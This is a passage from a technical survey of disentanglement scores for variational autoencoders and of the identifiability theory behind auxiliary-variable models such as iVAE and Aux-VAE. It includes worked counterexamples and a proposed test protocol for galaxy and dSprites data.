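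*Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* points out that both scores also approach zero as the latents lose information about the factors. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the latents are entangled or uninformative.

### Trained predictors and one-to-one matching

DCI, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, consists of three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It trains a predictor for each factor from all the latents together and records $R_{lj}$, the importance of latent $l$ for predicting factor $j$. Dividing each latent's importances by their sum gives shares $p_{lj}$, and the disentanglement of latent $l$ is

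$$D_l = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} p_{lj}\log_d p_{lj}$$

The disentanglement score $D_l$ of latent $l$ is 1 if the latent helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score measures modularity by averaging $D_l$ over the latents, weighted by each latent's total importance for predicting the factors. Completeness measures compactness by scoring each factor in the same way, and is highest when only one latent helps to predict the factor. Informativeness is how accurately the predictors recover the factors from the latents.

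Because of the weighting, the disentanglement score can be high even when the code barely captures one of the factors. In one example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues, the first latent has importance 1 for the first factor and 0 for the second, while the other latent has importances of 0.01 and 0.09. The code barely captures the second factor, but the score is 0.957 because the weak latent has little weight. The score can also be too low. With 11 factors and 11 latents, it is only 0.6 when 80% of each latent's importance is for its own factor and 2% is for each of the others.

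The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) requires a one-to-one match. It pairs each factor with a different latent, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest average correlation:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\mathrm{Corr}(s_j, z_{\pi(j)})\right|$$

With rank correlation instead of ordinary correlation, a latent that equals the cube of the radius scores 1. For named latents, the score should pair factor $j$ with latent $j$ instead of taking the maximum, so that it falls if two latents swap places.

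In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found 62 papers on related topics from major conferences between 2020 and 2025. MCC was the most common score, used in 25 papers, while 9 used linear probe accuracy and 2 used DCI. Joshi and colleagues then tested the scores on codes they constructed by formula, so any misleading result had to come from the score rather than from poor training.

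Several results matter for alignment. Their version of MCC averages only over matched pairs, so a code that kept one factor perfectly and lost all the others scored 1. DCI's disentanglement and completeness can also reach 1 with factors missing, because a factor that no latent predicts has no weight. When every latent was a linear mixture of all the factors, disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of latents per factor grew from 1.5 to 10, although the latents were no less mixed. The linear probe avoided most false alarms, but it can't distinguish an aligned code from a rotated one. (Correlated factors also inflate MCC.)

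Random codes can also score well. They had an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many latents as test images and as many factors as latents. Joshi and colleagues show that the chance level grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln d_z / n}$ for $d_z$ latents and $n$ images. With ten latents, this is about 0.07 for 1,000 images and 0.30 for 50. They recommend using at least ten images per latent and a random encoder as a baseline.

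### Pairs of images that share a factor

Consistency and restrictiveness can also serve as scores. Shu and colleagues divide the squared difference in the definition by its value for unrelated images. For a single latent $j$ of the encoder $e$, with images from the true generator $g^*$, the normalized consistency score is

$$\tilde{c}_j = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\big(e_j(g^*(s_j, s_{\setminus j})) - e_j(g^*(s_j, s'_{\setminus j}))\big)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\big(e_j(g^*(s)) - e_j(g^*(s'))\big)^2\right]}$$

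The numerator, from pairs that share factor $j$, equals twice the latent's average variance at a fixed value of the factor. The denominator, from unrelated pairs, equals twice its total variance. Therefore

$$\tilde{c}_j = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(z_j\,|\,s_j)]}{\mathrm{Var}(z_j)}$$

The score is the share of a latent's variance that its paired factor accounts for. For a latent paired with radius, the score is 1 if the latent is any function of radius, 0.5 if it is an equal sum of radius and flux, and 0 if it tracks flux instead. Latent $j$ is always compared with factor $j$, so reordering the latents changes the score.

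The older FactorVAE metric uses a similar experiment but is much easier to satisfy. It holds a factor fixed, finds the latent that varies least compared with its normal spread, and checks whether that latent identifies the factor. Sepliarskaia and colleagues built a representation in which each of three latents mixed all three factors in nearly equal amounts, such as $0.5s_1 + 0.4s_2 + 0.5s_3$. It got a perfect FactorVAE score because a different latent varied least for each factor. The three latents would have consistency scores of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.53.

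The restrictiveness score, conversely, measures how much all the other latents move when only factor $j$ changes, again compared with unrelated images. Because it pools those latents, the score can stay high even if one of them also tracks factor $j$. In a model with ten equally variable latents, an exact copy of the radius in one of the other nine lowers the score only to 0.89.

Shu and colleagues found a strong correlation between consistency and restrictiveness in 864 models they trained on Shapes3D, although neither property implies the other. They attribute the correlation to the models' own biases but do not establish the cause, so a good result on one property is weak evidence of a good result on the other in a new kind of model.

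### The Linear Disentanglement Score

Ganguli and colleagues wanted a score that would be cheap to compute and need no trained predictors. Their Linear Disentanglement Score (LDS) is the one they used to tune Aux-VAE, and they print it as

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\max_l \mathrm{Corr}(u_j, z_l)}{\sum_{l=1}^{d}|\mathrm{Corr}(u_j, z_l)|}$$

The printed formula seems to contain two errors. The numerator has no absolute value, so a latent that exactly reverses its factor would get no credit. The sum covers only $d$ latents, so it would miss copies among the residual latents. The calculations below use a version with absolute values and a sum over all $d_z$ latents, which fits the paper's stated range of $1/d_z$ to 1.

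Each term is the largest correlation in a factor's row divided by the row's sum. The table compares each term with the SAP term for the same row.

| Correlations of one factor with three latents | LDS term | SAP term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 0.09, 0.01, 0 | 0.9 | 0.008 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 0.71, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

LDS doesn't depend on the strength of the match. A latent with a correlation of 0.09 is useless as a measurement, but it scores as well as one with 0.9. For the same reason, an encoder that returned ten random numbers for each image would average about 0.24, and a larger test set wouldn't bring that closer to zero.

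The last row comes from a latent that is the sum of two independent factors with equal variances. Its correlation with each is 0.71, so if the other latents carry neither factor, both factors score 1 and LDS is perfect. Ganguli and colleagues criticize SAP because a high score may not rule out a latent that captures several factors, and they present LDS as more comprehensive on this point, but LDS does worse than SAP in this example. A simple fix is to do the same calculation for each latent across the factors, which gives 0.5 for the mixed latent.

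LDS also misses purely nonlinear dependence. Suppose one latent equals a shear component, which is distributed symmetrically around zero, and a residual latent equals its square. The square has zero correlation with the shear, so LDS and SAP are both 1 for that factor. MIG detects the repeated information. If the shear takes 20 equally likely values, its square determines the shear except for its sign, and the MIG term is 0.23.

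All of these scores test the encoder. They differ in what they measure and what they need:

| Score | Main property | Any order of latents? | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | compactness | yes | factor values |
| SAP, LDS | compactness, for linear relationships | yes | factor values |
| DCI disentanglement | modularity | yes | factor values, trained predictors |
| DCI completeness | compactness | yes | factor values, trained predictors |
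| DCI informativeness | whether the whole code reveals the factor | yes | factor values, trained predictors |
| MCC | a separate latent for each factor | yes | factor values |
| Consistency | the latent responds only to its factor | no | pairs that share the factor |
| Restrictiveness | the factor moves only its latent | no | pairs that differ only in the factor |

The next table shows five of these measures for radius in four of the earlier hard cases and in a swap. In the cube case, $z_1 = r^3$. In the copy case, $z_1 = r$ and a residual latent repeats it. In the sum case, $z_1 = r + f$ and $z_2 = f$. In the spread case, ten latents share the radius equally. In the swap, $z_1$ is the flux and $z_2$ is the radius.

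| Score for radius | Cube | Copy | Sum | Spread | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 1 (0.64 in 20 bins) | 0 | at most 0.17 | 0 | 1 |
| SAP | 0.84 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| LDS | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| MCC | 0.92 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Consistency of $z_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | at least 0.1 | 0 |

Only consistency detects the swap, and it accepts the copy, so no single score is enough.

The choice of score also changes which method ranks first. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compared several VAEs on Shapes3D, with three seeds each. A variant of DIP-VAE had the best DCI (0.867) and FactorVAE (0.996) scores, while β-VAE had the best MIG (0.169) and SAP (0.224).

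### The Aux-VAE comparison

Ganguli and colleagues compared Aux-VAE with β-VAE, which uses no labels, and IDVAE, which does. The table gives LDS, with SAP in brackets.

| Data and auxiliary variables | Aux-VAE | IDVAE | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, all five | 0.88 (0.81) | 0.65 (0.72) | 0.48 (0.39) |
| Galaxies, radius and both shears | 0.94 (0.89) | 0.73 (0.74) | – |
| Galaxies, flux and psf | 0.81 (0.84) | 0.59 (0.68) | – |
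| dSprites | 0.83 (0.78) | 0.39 (0.43) | 0.26 (0.27) |
| Cars3D | 0.93 (0.85) | 0.67 (0.55) | 0.21 (0.18) |

Aux-VAE scores highest in every row on both SAP and LDS. Its margin is largest on dSprites and smallest on the galaxies with all five variables, where its SAP score is 0.09 higher than IDVAE's. IDVAE's galaxy scores are higher on SAP than on LDS, which suggests one strong match per factor plus several weak correlations, as in the row 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 above. SAP squares the correlations, so the weak ones nearly vanish, while LDS adds them up.

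An average score can hide a factor that the model missed. A model that captured four factors perfectly and missed the fifth entirely would have a SAP score of 0.80, almost the same as Aux-VAE's 0.81 for all five variables. With only flux and psf, the average is 0.84, so neither can score below 0.68. At least in that model, a latent did capture psf, the factor that affects the images least.

The comparison favors Aux-VAE because its training penalties already reward nearly the same pattern of correlations that LDS measures. SAP isn't an independent check, since it uses squares of the same correlations. The results show that the training objective improves the score, but they don't rule out latents depending nonlinearly on factors they aren't meant to represent.

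Tuning also differed between the models. For the galaxies, Ganguli and colleagues chose the settings of all three models using reconstruction error and LDS. They tried 27 combinations of settings for Aux-VAE and four values of β for β-VAE, choosing β = 10. On Cars3D and dSprites, they gave Aux-VAE its own settings for each dataset but took β-VAE's value of 5 from Mita and colleagues. They say the Aux-VAE search used validation images but call its results test scores. The chosen setting's LDS in that search, 0.88, is also the published score for all five variables, so the final score may come from the same images as the tuning. This probably inflated it only slightly, since their selection rule led them to pass over settings with higher LDS.

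The table doesn't report how much the scores vary across random seeds, which made a large difference to the unsupervised methods that Locatello and colleagues tested. Seeds are unlikely to explain Aux-VAE's large advantage on dSprites, but its smallest leads are less certain. The table also can't show whether each latent matches the factor it is named after, because reordering the latents doesn't change either score.

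### What traversals show and miss

A traversal tests the decoder directly by varying one latent at a time, so it can miss a factor that depends on several. In the galaxy model with labels for radius and shear, Ganguli and colleagues found that varying each guided latent changed the expected property, while varying a residual latent caused no noticeable change. Yet their scatterplots suggested that the residual latents jointly represented flux. Flux may have been spread over several latents, none of which changed the image much alone.

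The choice of pictures also matters. The main galaxy figure shows only the six most sensitive of each model's ten latents. The dSprites traversals for Aux-VAE use only one kind of shape, so they can't show whether the scale latent works equally well for squares and hearts. Shu and colleagues test this by arranging traversals in a grid. Each row holds the other latents at a different random setting, and each column sets the chosen latent to the same value. Only size changes along a row if the latent controls nothing else, and all the objects in a column have the same size if no other latent affects size.

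The range over which each latent is varied is also a choice. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) found that ranges centred on each image's encoded value identified informative latents better than one fixed range for all. A range from −3 to 3 would be especially misleading for Aux-VAE. Its guided latents run from about 0 to 1 in training, so most of the pictures would be decoded from values outside the training range.

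Lang and colleagues also turned traversals into a score for data with no known factors. They vary each latent, record how much every output feature changes, and store the variances in a table $A$ with one row per latent. The core of their score is

$$\frac{\sum_{k<l}\sum_i \big|A_{ki} - A_{li}\big|}{\sum_{k<l}\sum_i (A_{ki} + A_{li})}$$

The score starts from a value that is 1 if every latent affects different features and 0 if all latents affect the same features equally. Two adjustments then lower it when the latents leave features unexplained or when one latent accounts for most of the effect on the features. On two simulated tables with known factors, the score ranked models in much the same order as older supervised scores did. It would suit galaxy images less well because radius and flux change many of the same pixels, so even a perfectly aligned model would be marked down. The score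 also can't identify which factor a latent represents.

When a model is trained without labels, a latent's position can change from one run to the next. Lang and colleagues therefore match latents with similar effects across runs before averaging the tables. Aux-VAE's guided latents shouldn't need this step, and one that changed position would have failed to align as intended.

Another decoder test adds random noise to a whole group of latents and measures how similar the decoded images remain to the originals. Ganguli and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 test galaxies. When the labels covered only flux and psf, adding noise to the residual latents greatly reduced the similarity, so the decoder was clearly using them. The test doesn't show which factors those latents carried.

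### Directions instead of axes

A code can represent each factor cleanly along a direction that isn't one of its axes. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker look for these directions in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025). To find the direction for radius, for example, they encode images that have the same radius but differ in every other factor, and find the direction in which the codes vary least. They repeat this for other radii and choose the direction that agrees best with all the results. They then project the codes onto the directions for all the factors and compute MIG, treating each direction as a latent.

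Each method was trained with ten seeds. The change in score can be large. On Shapes3D, the MIG of AVAE, an autoencoder that closely matches its aggregate posterior to the prior, rose from 0.08 to 0.67. AVAE had apparently separated the factors well but rotated them away from the axes. β-TCVAE, a VAE from Chen and colleagues that penalizes dependence between latents, had the best ordinary score on Shapes3D, but its MIG rose only from 0.40 to 0.46. On dSprites, its MIG fell slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18.

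A high score for directions with a low score for axes is a useful diagnosis because, if the directions are nearly perpendicular, a rotation after training can turn them into named axes. A high direction score doesn't show that the original latents are aligned, since the procedure uses knowledge of the factors to find the best directions before scoring them. The published procedure also doesn't rescale the latents, so a latent that hardly varies could be the direction of least variation for every factor.

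### A test protocol

These failures suggest a sequence of tests for a model with named latents. The tests assume independent factors and a simulator or dataset with known factor values.

1. Assign each factor to a latent before training, and never reorder the latents afterwards. Give every method the same number of settings to try, with several seeds for each. Tune on validation images, and include at least one score in the results that neither the training loss nor the tuning used.
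2. On test images, publish the full table of correlations between factors and latents, using both ordinary and rank correlation. Each factor should correlate strongly with its own latent and hardly at all with the others. The table exposes swaps, sums, weak matches and lost factors that an average can hide.
3. Train one flexible predictor of each factor from its own latent and another from all the remaining latents together. The second predictor should do no better than guessing. This test catches squares and copies. It also catches the residual latent that records whether the two shears have the same sign, because that latent and the other shear's latent together reveal the sign of the missing one.
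4. Render pairs of images that share one factor, and compute the consistency of its latent. Redraw every other factor that the simulator controls, including any that had no labels in training. Flux that leaks into the radius latent then shows up even if the model never saw a flux label.
5. Decode a grid. Start from many different test images, set the radius latent to the same few values in each, and stay within the range that occurred in training. Measure the radius of the decoded galaxies with a separate estimator trained on simulated images, since the model's own encoder may be unreliable on decoded images. The measured radius should depend only on the radius latent, and the other measured factors shouldn't change along with it.
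6. Shuffle the codes among the test images and repeat the second and third tests. The shuffled codes have the same distribution as the real ones but no connection to the images, so their results show how much of each score is due to chance.

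## What auxiliary variables can and cannot identify

Tests on a trained model show whether its latents came out aligned, but not whether the labels made that outcome inevitable. Another run might fit the same data equally well with different latents. Identifiability theory asks what follows from a perfect fit. A model is identifiable if any two parameter settings that give the data the same distribution must be the same setting:

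$$p_\theta(x) = p_{\theta'}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \theta'$$

Most proofs establish a weaker result, in which the two parameter settings may differ by a stated kind of transformation, such as reordering the latents. With an auxiliary variable, the premise becomes $p_\theta(x|u) = p_{\theta'}(x|u)$ for every $u$. This premise is stronger because the two models must agree separately for each value of $u$.

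### Independent component analysis with an extra variable

The theory comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. ICA works when the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, but it fails when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019) recall in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* that for any two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ there is a function $g(x_1, x_2)$ that is independent of $x_1$. Any observed variable could therefore be called a source if independence were the only criterion.

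The structure of time series can make the sources identifiable. Time-contrastive learning cuts a series into segments and trains a network to recognize which segment a data point $x$ came from, so the network must learn how the sources' distributions change over time. Permutation-contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish real pairs of consecutive points from random pairs. Hyvärinen and colleagues put both methods into one framework by replacing time with any observed variable $u$. They assume that the sources are independent given $u$, and train a network to tell real pairs $(x, u)$ from pairs with shuffled $u$. With unlimited data, the network's features recover each source up to an invertible function of that source alone. The main condition is that $u$ affects the sources in sufficiently varied ways, which requires at least $2n+1$ values of $u$ for $n$ sources.

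Hyvärinen and colleagues warn against computing the auxiliary variable $u$ from the data. If $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $u = x_1$, then $s_1 = u - s_2$, so the two sources are dependent given $u$. The same could happen with galaxies if $u$ is the total light in the image. When some of a large galaxy's light falls outside the frame, two galaxies with the same total but different radii must have different fluxes. Radius and flux are then dependent given $u$, even if they were originally independent. A simulator's radius setting doesn't have this problem, because fixing the radius creates no link between the other factors.

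### The premises of the iVAE theorem

Khemakhem and colleagues brought this theory to VAEs, which also have a decoder, allow noise and can use fewer latents than there are pixels. They write an image as $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ gives the noise-free image and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $z$. Their first theorem has four main premises:

1. The decoder function $f$ is injective, so different codes always give different noise-free images.
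2. The latents are independent of one another given $u$.
3. Each latent's distribution given $u$ belongs to an exponential family with $k$ sufficient statistics. These must be differentiable almost everywhere, and none may be a linear combination of the others on any region of positive size.
4. There are $k d_z + 1$ values of $u$ for which the matrix $L$ below is invertible, where $d_z$ is the number of latents.

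$$L = \big(w(u_1) - w(u_0),\; \ldots,\; w(u_{k d_z}) - w(u_0)\big)$$

Here $w(u)$ stacks the weights of all the latents' sufficient statistics into one list. (There is also a technical condition on the noise, which Gaussian noise meets.)

The theorem's injectivity assumption is easy to violate. In dSprites, turning a square by 90 degrees gives the same picture, so an accurate decoder must produce the same image for both orientations and can't be injective. A decoder that ignores one of its latents isn't injective either, so the theorem doesn't cover a ten-latent VAE that represents five galaxy factors and leaves five latents unused.

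The fourth premise depends partly on how many values $u$ takes. A Gaussian whose mean and variance both change with $u$ has $k = 2$, so five latents need at least 11 values of $u$. The shape label in dSprites has three values, which is enough for only one such latent.

The values of $u$ must also change the latents' distributions in different ways. Khemakhem and colleagues give an example of two Gaussian latents with mean 0 and variances $u$ and $u^2$. Only the weights on $z_1^2$ and $z_2^2$ change with $u$, so $k = 1$ and three values of $u$ suffice. For $u = 1, 2, 3$, the columns of $L$ are $(1/4, 3/8)$ and $(1/3, 4/9)$, which are not proportional, so the matrix is invertible. If both variances equalled $u$, the columns would be $(1/4, 1/4)$ and $(1/3, 1/3)$, and the premise would fail however many values $u$ took. Rotating the latents would then leave their distribution unchanged at every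 $u$.

### Why the latents match up to a linear map

Suppose two models, one with a tilde and one without, give every image the same probability at every value of $u$. The proof first removes the noise. Both models add the same noise, so if their noisy images have the same distribution, their noise-free images must too. Let $z = f^{-1}(x)$ and $\tilde z = \tilde f^{-1}(x)$ be the codes that the two models assign to a noise-free image $x$. The log-density of $x$ in the first model is

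$$\log p(x|u) = w(u)\cdot t(z) + (\text{terms in } x \text{ only}) + (\text{terms in } u \text{ only})$$

where $t(z)$ stacks all the sufficient statistics. The second model has an expression of the same form, and the two must be equal. Now write this equation for $u_0$ and subtract it from the equation for each other value $u_l$. All the terms in $x$ only cancel, including those that describe how the decoder stretches space, and what remains is

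$$\big(w(u_l) - w(u_0)\big)\cdot t(z) = \big(\tilde w(u_l) - \tilde w(u_0)\big)\cdot \tilde t(\tilde z) + \text{constant}$$

Stacking these equations gives $L^\top t(z)$ on the left. Since $L$ is invertible, one can solve for $t(z)$:

$$t(z) = A\,\tilde t(\tilde z) + h, \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1}\tilde L^\top$$

The vector $h$ is constant, and a further step shows that $A$ is invertible. The two models' sufficient statistics therefore differ only by a linear map and a shift. This is a much stronger guarantee than images alone provide, but a linear map can still mix radius with flux.

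### When the linear map becomes a reordering

Khemakhem and colleagues give two sets of conditions that remove the mixing. The first applies when each latent has at least two sufficient statistics, and it requires the statistics and the decoder to be smooth enough. For Gaussians with changing means and variances, the statistics are $z$ and $z^2$. Suppose the second model's latents were a rotated version of the first's, with $z_1 = (\tilde z_1 + \tilde z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

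$$z_1^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\tilde z_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\tilde z_2^2 + \tilde z_1 \tilde z_2$$

The product $\tilde z_1 \tilde z_2$ isn't one of the second model's statistics, so no matrix $A$ can produce it, and the theorem excludes this rotation.

The other set of conditions covers a single statistic per latent, which must be non-monotonic, like $z^2$. For the recovered latents to be mixtures of the true ones, an equation such as $z_1^2 = \tilde z_1^2 + \tilde z_2^2$ would have to hold. With two latents, the left-hand side is zero along a line of codes and the right-hand side is zero only at one point, so the equation cannot hold.

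Gaussians in which only the mean changes with $u$ are an exception. Their only statistic is $z$ itself, and a learned prior can rotate with the latents, so no amount of data can rule out the rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues had found the same kind of linear ambiguity for exponential families with a single statistic.

Even in the favourable cases, the latents' order, signs and scales remain unknown.

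### The simulation and the limits of the guarantee

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with five sources, five observed variables and 40 segments of 1,000 points each. The auxiliary variable $u$ was the segment number. Each source always had mean 0, and only its variance changed between segments, taking random values between 0.5 and 3. They mixed the sources with a random four-layer network and added a little noise. The theorem requires six values of $u$ here, so 40 segments were more than enough.

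The iVAE recovered the sources with an average correlation (MCC) above 95%. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE did not recover them well, and the iVAE's lead grew with the number of latents. To score this well, the iVAE's encoder must have found the source values in the data rather than just copying $u$, because the segment number $u$ indicates how widely a source varies but not whether its value is high or low.

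In a second test, Khemakhem and colleagues made the mean of one source change so much between segments that a classifier could recognize the segments without separating the sources. Time-contrastive learning then failed to recover the sources, but iVAE recovered them.

In all these tests, the data came from a model of the kind the theorem assumes. The step from identifiability to successful training needs more. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that an iVAE learns the true parameters, up to the stated transformations, if three conditions hold:

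- The encoder's family of distributions includes the true posterior.
- Training finds the best possible value of the ELBO.
- There is unlimited data.

None of these conditions is likely to hold exactly. With a nonlinear decoder, the true posterior is rarely a Gaussian with uncorrelated coordinates, and training can stop at a local optimum.

The original publication also claimed that the theorem covered discrete data, such as images with only black and white pixels. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim in a corrigendum. A continuous latent can take infinitely many values, but a fixed number of binary pixels can form only finitely many images, so the map from latents to images can't be injective. Khemakhem and colleagues kept a simulation with 100 discrete variables and 10 latents, in which iVAE did better than an ordinary VAE. This suggests that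 some form of identifiability may hold for discrete data, but a proof would need a different approach.

### The theorem applied to Aux-VAE

The prior in Ganguli and colleagues' Aux-VAE looks like the worst case for identifiability. Each guided latent is a Gaussian with mean $u_j$ and constant variance $\tau^2$, so only the means change. The following argument is an inference from the iVAE proof, and neither paper states it as a theorem.

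Suppose at first that every latent is guided. The exception requires a learned prior, and Aux-VAE's is fixed. Any two Aux-VAE models therefore have the same weights, $w_j(u) = u_j/\tau^2$, and the same matrix $L$. In the proof, $\tilde L = L$ makes $A$ the identity matrix, and the constants cancel as well, leaving

$$z = \tilde z$$

Two models that fit the data perfectly must therefore assign every image the same code. This is stronger than iVAE's result because it also fixes the order, signs and scales of the latents.

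$L$ must still be invertible. With five labels, this means there must be six galaxies whose label vectors don't all lie in one four-dimensional hyperplane. The simulated galaxies easily meet this condition. It would fail if, for example, the radius and flux labels were equal for every galaxy. Swapping the two latents guided by those labels would then leave the prior unchanged.

Residual latents violate the condition that $L$ be invertible, because their prior is the same for every $u$ and each one adds a row of zeros to $L$. The subtraction step still works for the guided latents, because the residual latents' terms cancel along with everything else that doesn't depend on $u$. The guarantee therefore covers only the guided latents. For each value of the guided latents, any one-to-one transformation of the residual latents that preserves their standard Gaussian distribution fits equally well.

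Real training meets these assumptions only approximately. In the model, a galaxy's latent radius is its label plus noise, with a standard deviation of 0.125 when $\tau^2 = 1/64$, but GalSim draws each galaxy with exactly the radius on its label. Aux-VAE's encoder also never receives $u$, so it can't represent the true posterior exactly. Setting β to a value other than 1 also changes which solution is best.

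### Labelling only some of the factors

Shu and colleagues reach a similar split in a different way. They consider any method that reproduces the joint distribution of images and labels. Their first theorem is that if $(x, s_I)$ in the real data has the same distribution as $(g(z), z_I)$ in the model, then the latents $z_I$ are consistent with the factors $s_I$. Here $I$ is the set of labelled factors and $g$ is again the learned decoder.

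The proof takes two steps. For real images, the oracle's reading always equals the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e^*_I(x) - s_I\|^2 = 0$$

The generated pairs have the same joint distribution, so the same must hold for them:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e^*_I(g(z)) - z_I\|^2 = 0$$

The radius of a generated galaxy therefore equals its radius latent, whatever the other latents are. This guarantee also holds with weaker information, either pairs of images known to share a radius or pairs labeled by which galaxy is larger.

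Shu and colleagues' second theorem shows that none of these kinds of supervision guarantees restrictiveness, so changing the radius latent may change other factors too. The proof uses data with one labelled factor, an angle, and two unlabelled factors that give the coordinates of a point distributed uniformly over a disk. A faulty model rotates the point by the labelled angle. Because the disk is round, the rotated points have the same distribution as the originals at every angle, so the model matches the distribution of images and labels exactly.

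### A rotation that depends on radius

The same fault can occur in an Aux-VAE. Suppose only radius has a label, $z_1$ tracks it perfectly, and the residual latents $z_2$ and $z_3$ control the two shear components. Now build a second model by rotating the residual latents through an angle that grows with radius:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_2' \\ z_3' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha \\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} z_2 \\ z_3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = 90^\circ \times z_1$$

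The new decoder reads $z_1$, undoes the rotation and then applies the old decoder. The table shows the effect of increasing only the radius latent while the new residual latents stay fixed at (1, 0).

| Radius latent | Angle | Values that reach the old decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | (1, 0) |
| 0.5 | 45° | (0.71, −0.71) |
| 1 | 90° | (0, −1) |

As the radius latent varies, the galaxy grows as expected, but the direction in which it is stretched also turns from horizontal to diagonal, so the latent is consistent with radius but not restricted to it.

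At every radius, $z_2'$ and $z_3'$ have a standard Gaussian distribution, so the probability of the data doesn't change and the residual latents remain independent of the radius label. If the encoder's means are also spread evenly in all directions at each radius, the Aux-VAE penalties can't detect the rotation. Adding higher powers or products of variables wouldn't help, because there is no dependence to detect.

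Whether the ELBO changes depends on the encoder's noise. As with a fixed rotation, the encoder can generally output the rotated posterior only if the posterior is isotropic, with equal variances for the two latents. The divergence term then stays the same, because it depends on the means only through $\mu_2^2 + \mu_3^2$.

Reconstruction is unaffected only if the radius latent has almost no noise, because the decoder has to recover the angle from a sampled $z_1$. A standard deviation of 0.125 gives a root-mean-square error of about 11 degrees in the angle, which blurs the shear. With the $1/n$ rule for the prior variance, the standard deviation is 0.008 and the error is 0.7 degrees. The rotation therefore lowers the ELBO under the larger prior variance, although a slower rotation would lower it less.

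Testing for this fault requires changing the radius and checking whether the shear changes too. A network trained to predict radius from the residual latents would do no better than guessing, so this test would miss the fault. Traversing the radius latent would reveal it only if the starting galaxy is visibly stretched, because a round galaxy looks the same when rotated.

The rotation needs at least two residual latents. With only one, the smooth one-to-one maps that preserve a standard Gaussian are $z \to z$ and $z \to -z$, and a continuous decoder can't switch between them as the radius changes. Labelling all but one factor and allowing a single residual latent would therefore prevent the rotation. Another option is to train on pairs of images that differ in only one factor. Shu and colleagues show that this guarantees restrictiveness for that factor, as long as the model reproduces the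 distribution of the pairs. GalSim could easily produce pairs of galaxies that differ only in radius.

### Why trained models often do better

Shu and colleagues tested their predictions using generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that tries to distinguish generated images from real ones. Because GANs have no encoder, the researchers trained one afterwards to invert each generator. On Shapes3D, they usually supervised one factor at a time, and the scores largely followed the theory. Labels or pairs that shared the chosen factor raised its consistency, while pairs that differed only in that factor raised its restrictiveness. In six further settings, they combined two kinds of pairs whose overlap should isolate one factor. One setting contradicted the prediction, which they traced to a training option that kept the GAN from matching the data.

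Yet the two properties were strongly correlated across the 864 Shapes3D models, none of which had supervision that targeted both. Shu and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. They suspect the correlation misled earlier researchers into believing that labelling a factor is enough to disentangle it.

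A preference for simple functions may partly explain this, since a decoder that rotates the shear as the galaxy grows has to learn a more complicated function than one that does not. But all 864 models were GANs trained on one dataset of clean synthetic scenes. These results give some reason to expect that an Aux-VAE would avoid the rotation, but users should still check for it.

### Identifiability without an auxiliary variable

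If inductive bias helps identify the latents, labels may be less necessary than the iVAE theorem suggests. In *I Don't Need u*, Willetts and Paige (2021) trained 480 models on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and SVHN (house numbers). They compared iVAE, with the class label as $u$, against an ordinary VAE and VaDE, a VAE whose prior is a learned mixture of Gaussians. VaDE is in effect an iVAE that infers $u$ by clustering the images.

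Nobody knows the true factors behind these images, so Willetts and Paige retrained each model with ten random seeds and used MCC to measure how well the latents from different runs matched. VaDE and iVAE were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.422). The ordinary VAE did worse than iVAE (p = 0.029) and VaDE (p = 0.039), but Willetts and Paige consider the difference too small to matter much in practice.

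The comparison is weaker evidence about the value of labels than it seems. Each of the three datasets has ten classes, while the models had 50, 90 or 200 latents, each with a mean and a variance that depended on $u$. The iVAE theorem requires 101 values of $u$ for even 50 latents, so it doesn't cover these iVAEs. Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the models found the true factors. If an architecture biases training towards a particular mixture of radius and flux, every run could learn that mixture and score well.

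In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) develop a theory for models like VaDE. They assume that the latents follow a mixture of Gaussians and that the decoder is piecewise affine (made of linear pieces with shifts). ReLU networks, which are very common, have this form. The number of clusters can be unknown, and the latents may depend on one another even within a cluster.

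The results form a hierarchy. The weakest identifies the distribution of the latents up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). Under stronger assumptions about the decoder, the decoder is also identifiable up to such a map. Adding assumptions about the mixture leaves only the order, scale and shift of the latents undetermined, and the strongest result also identifies the hidden cluster variable.

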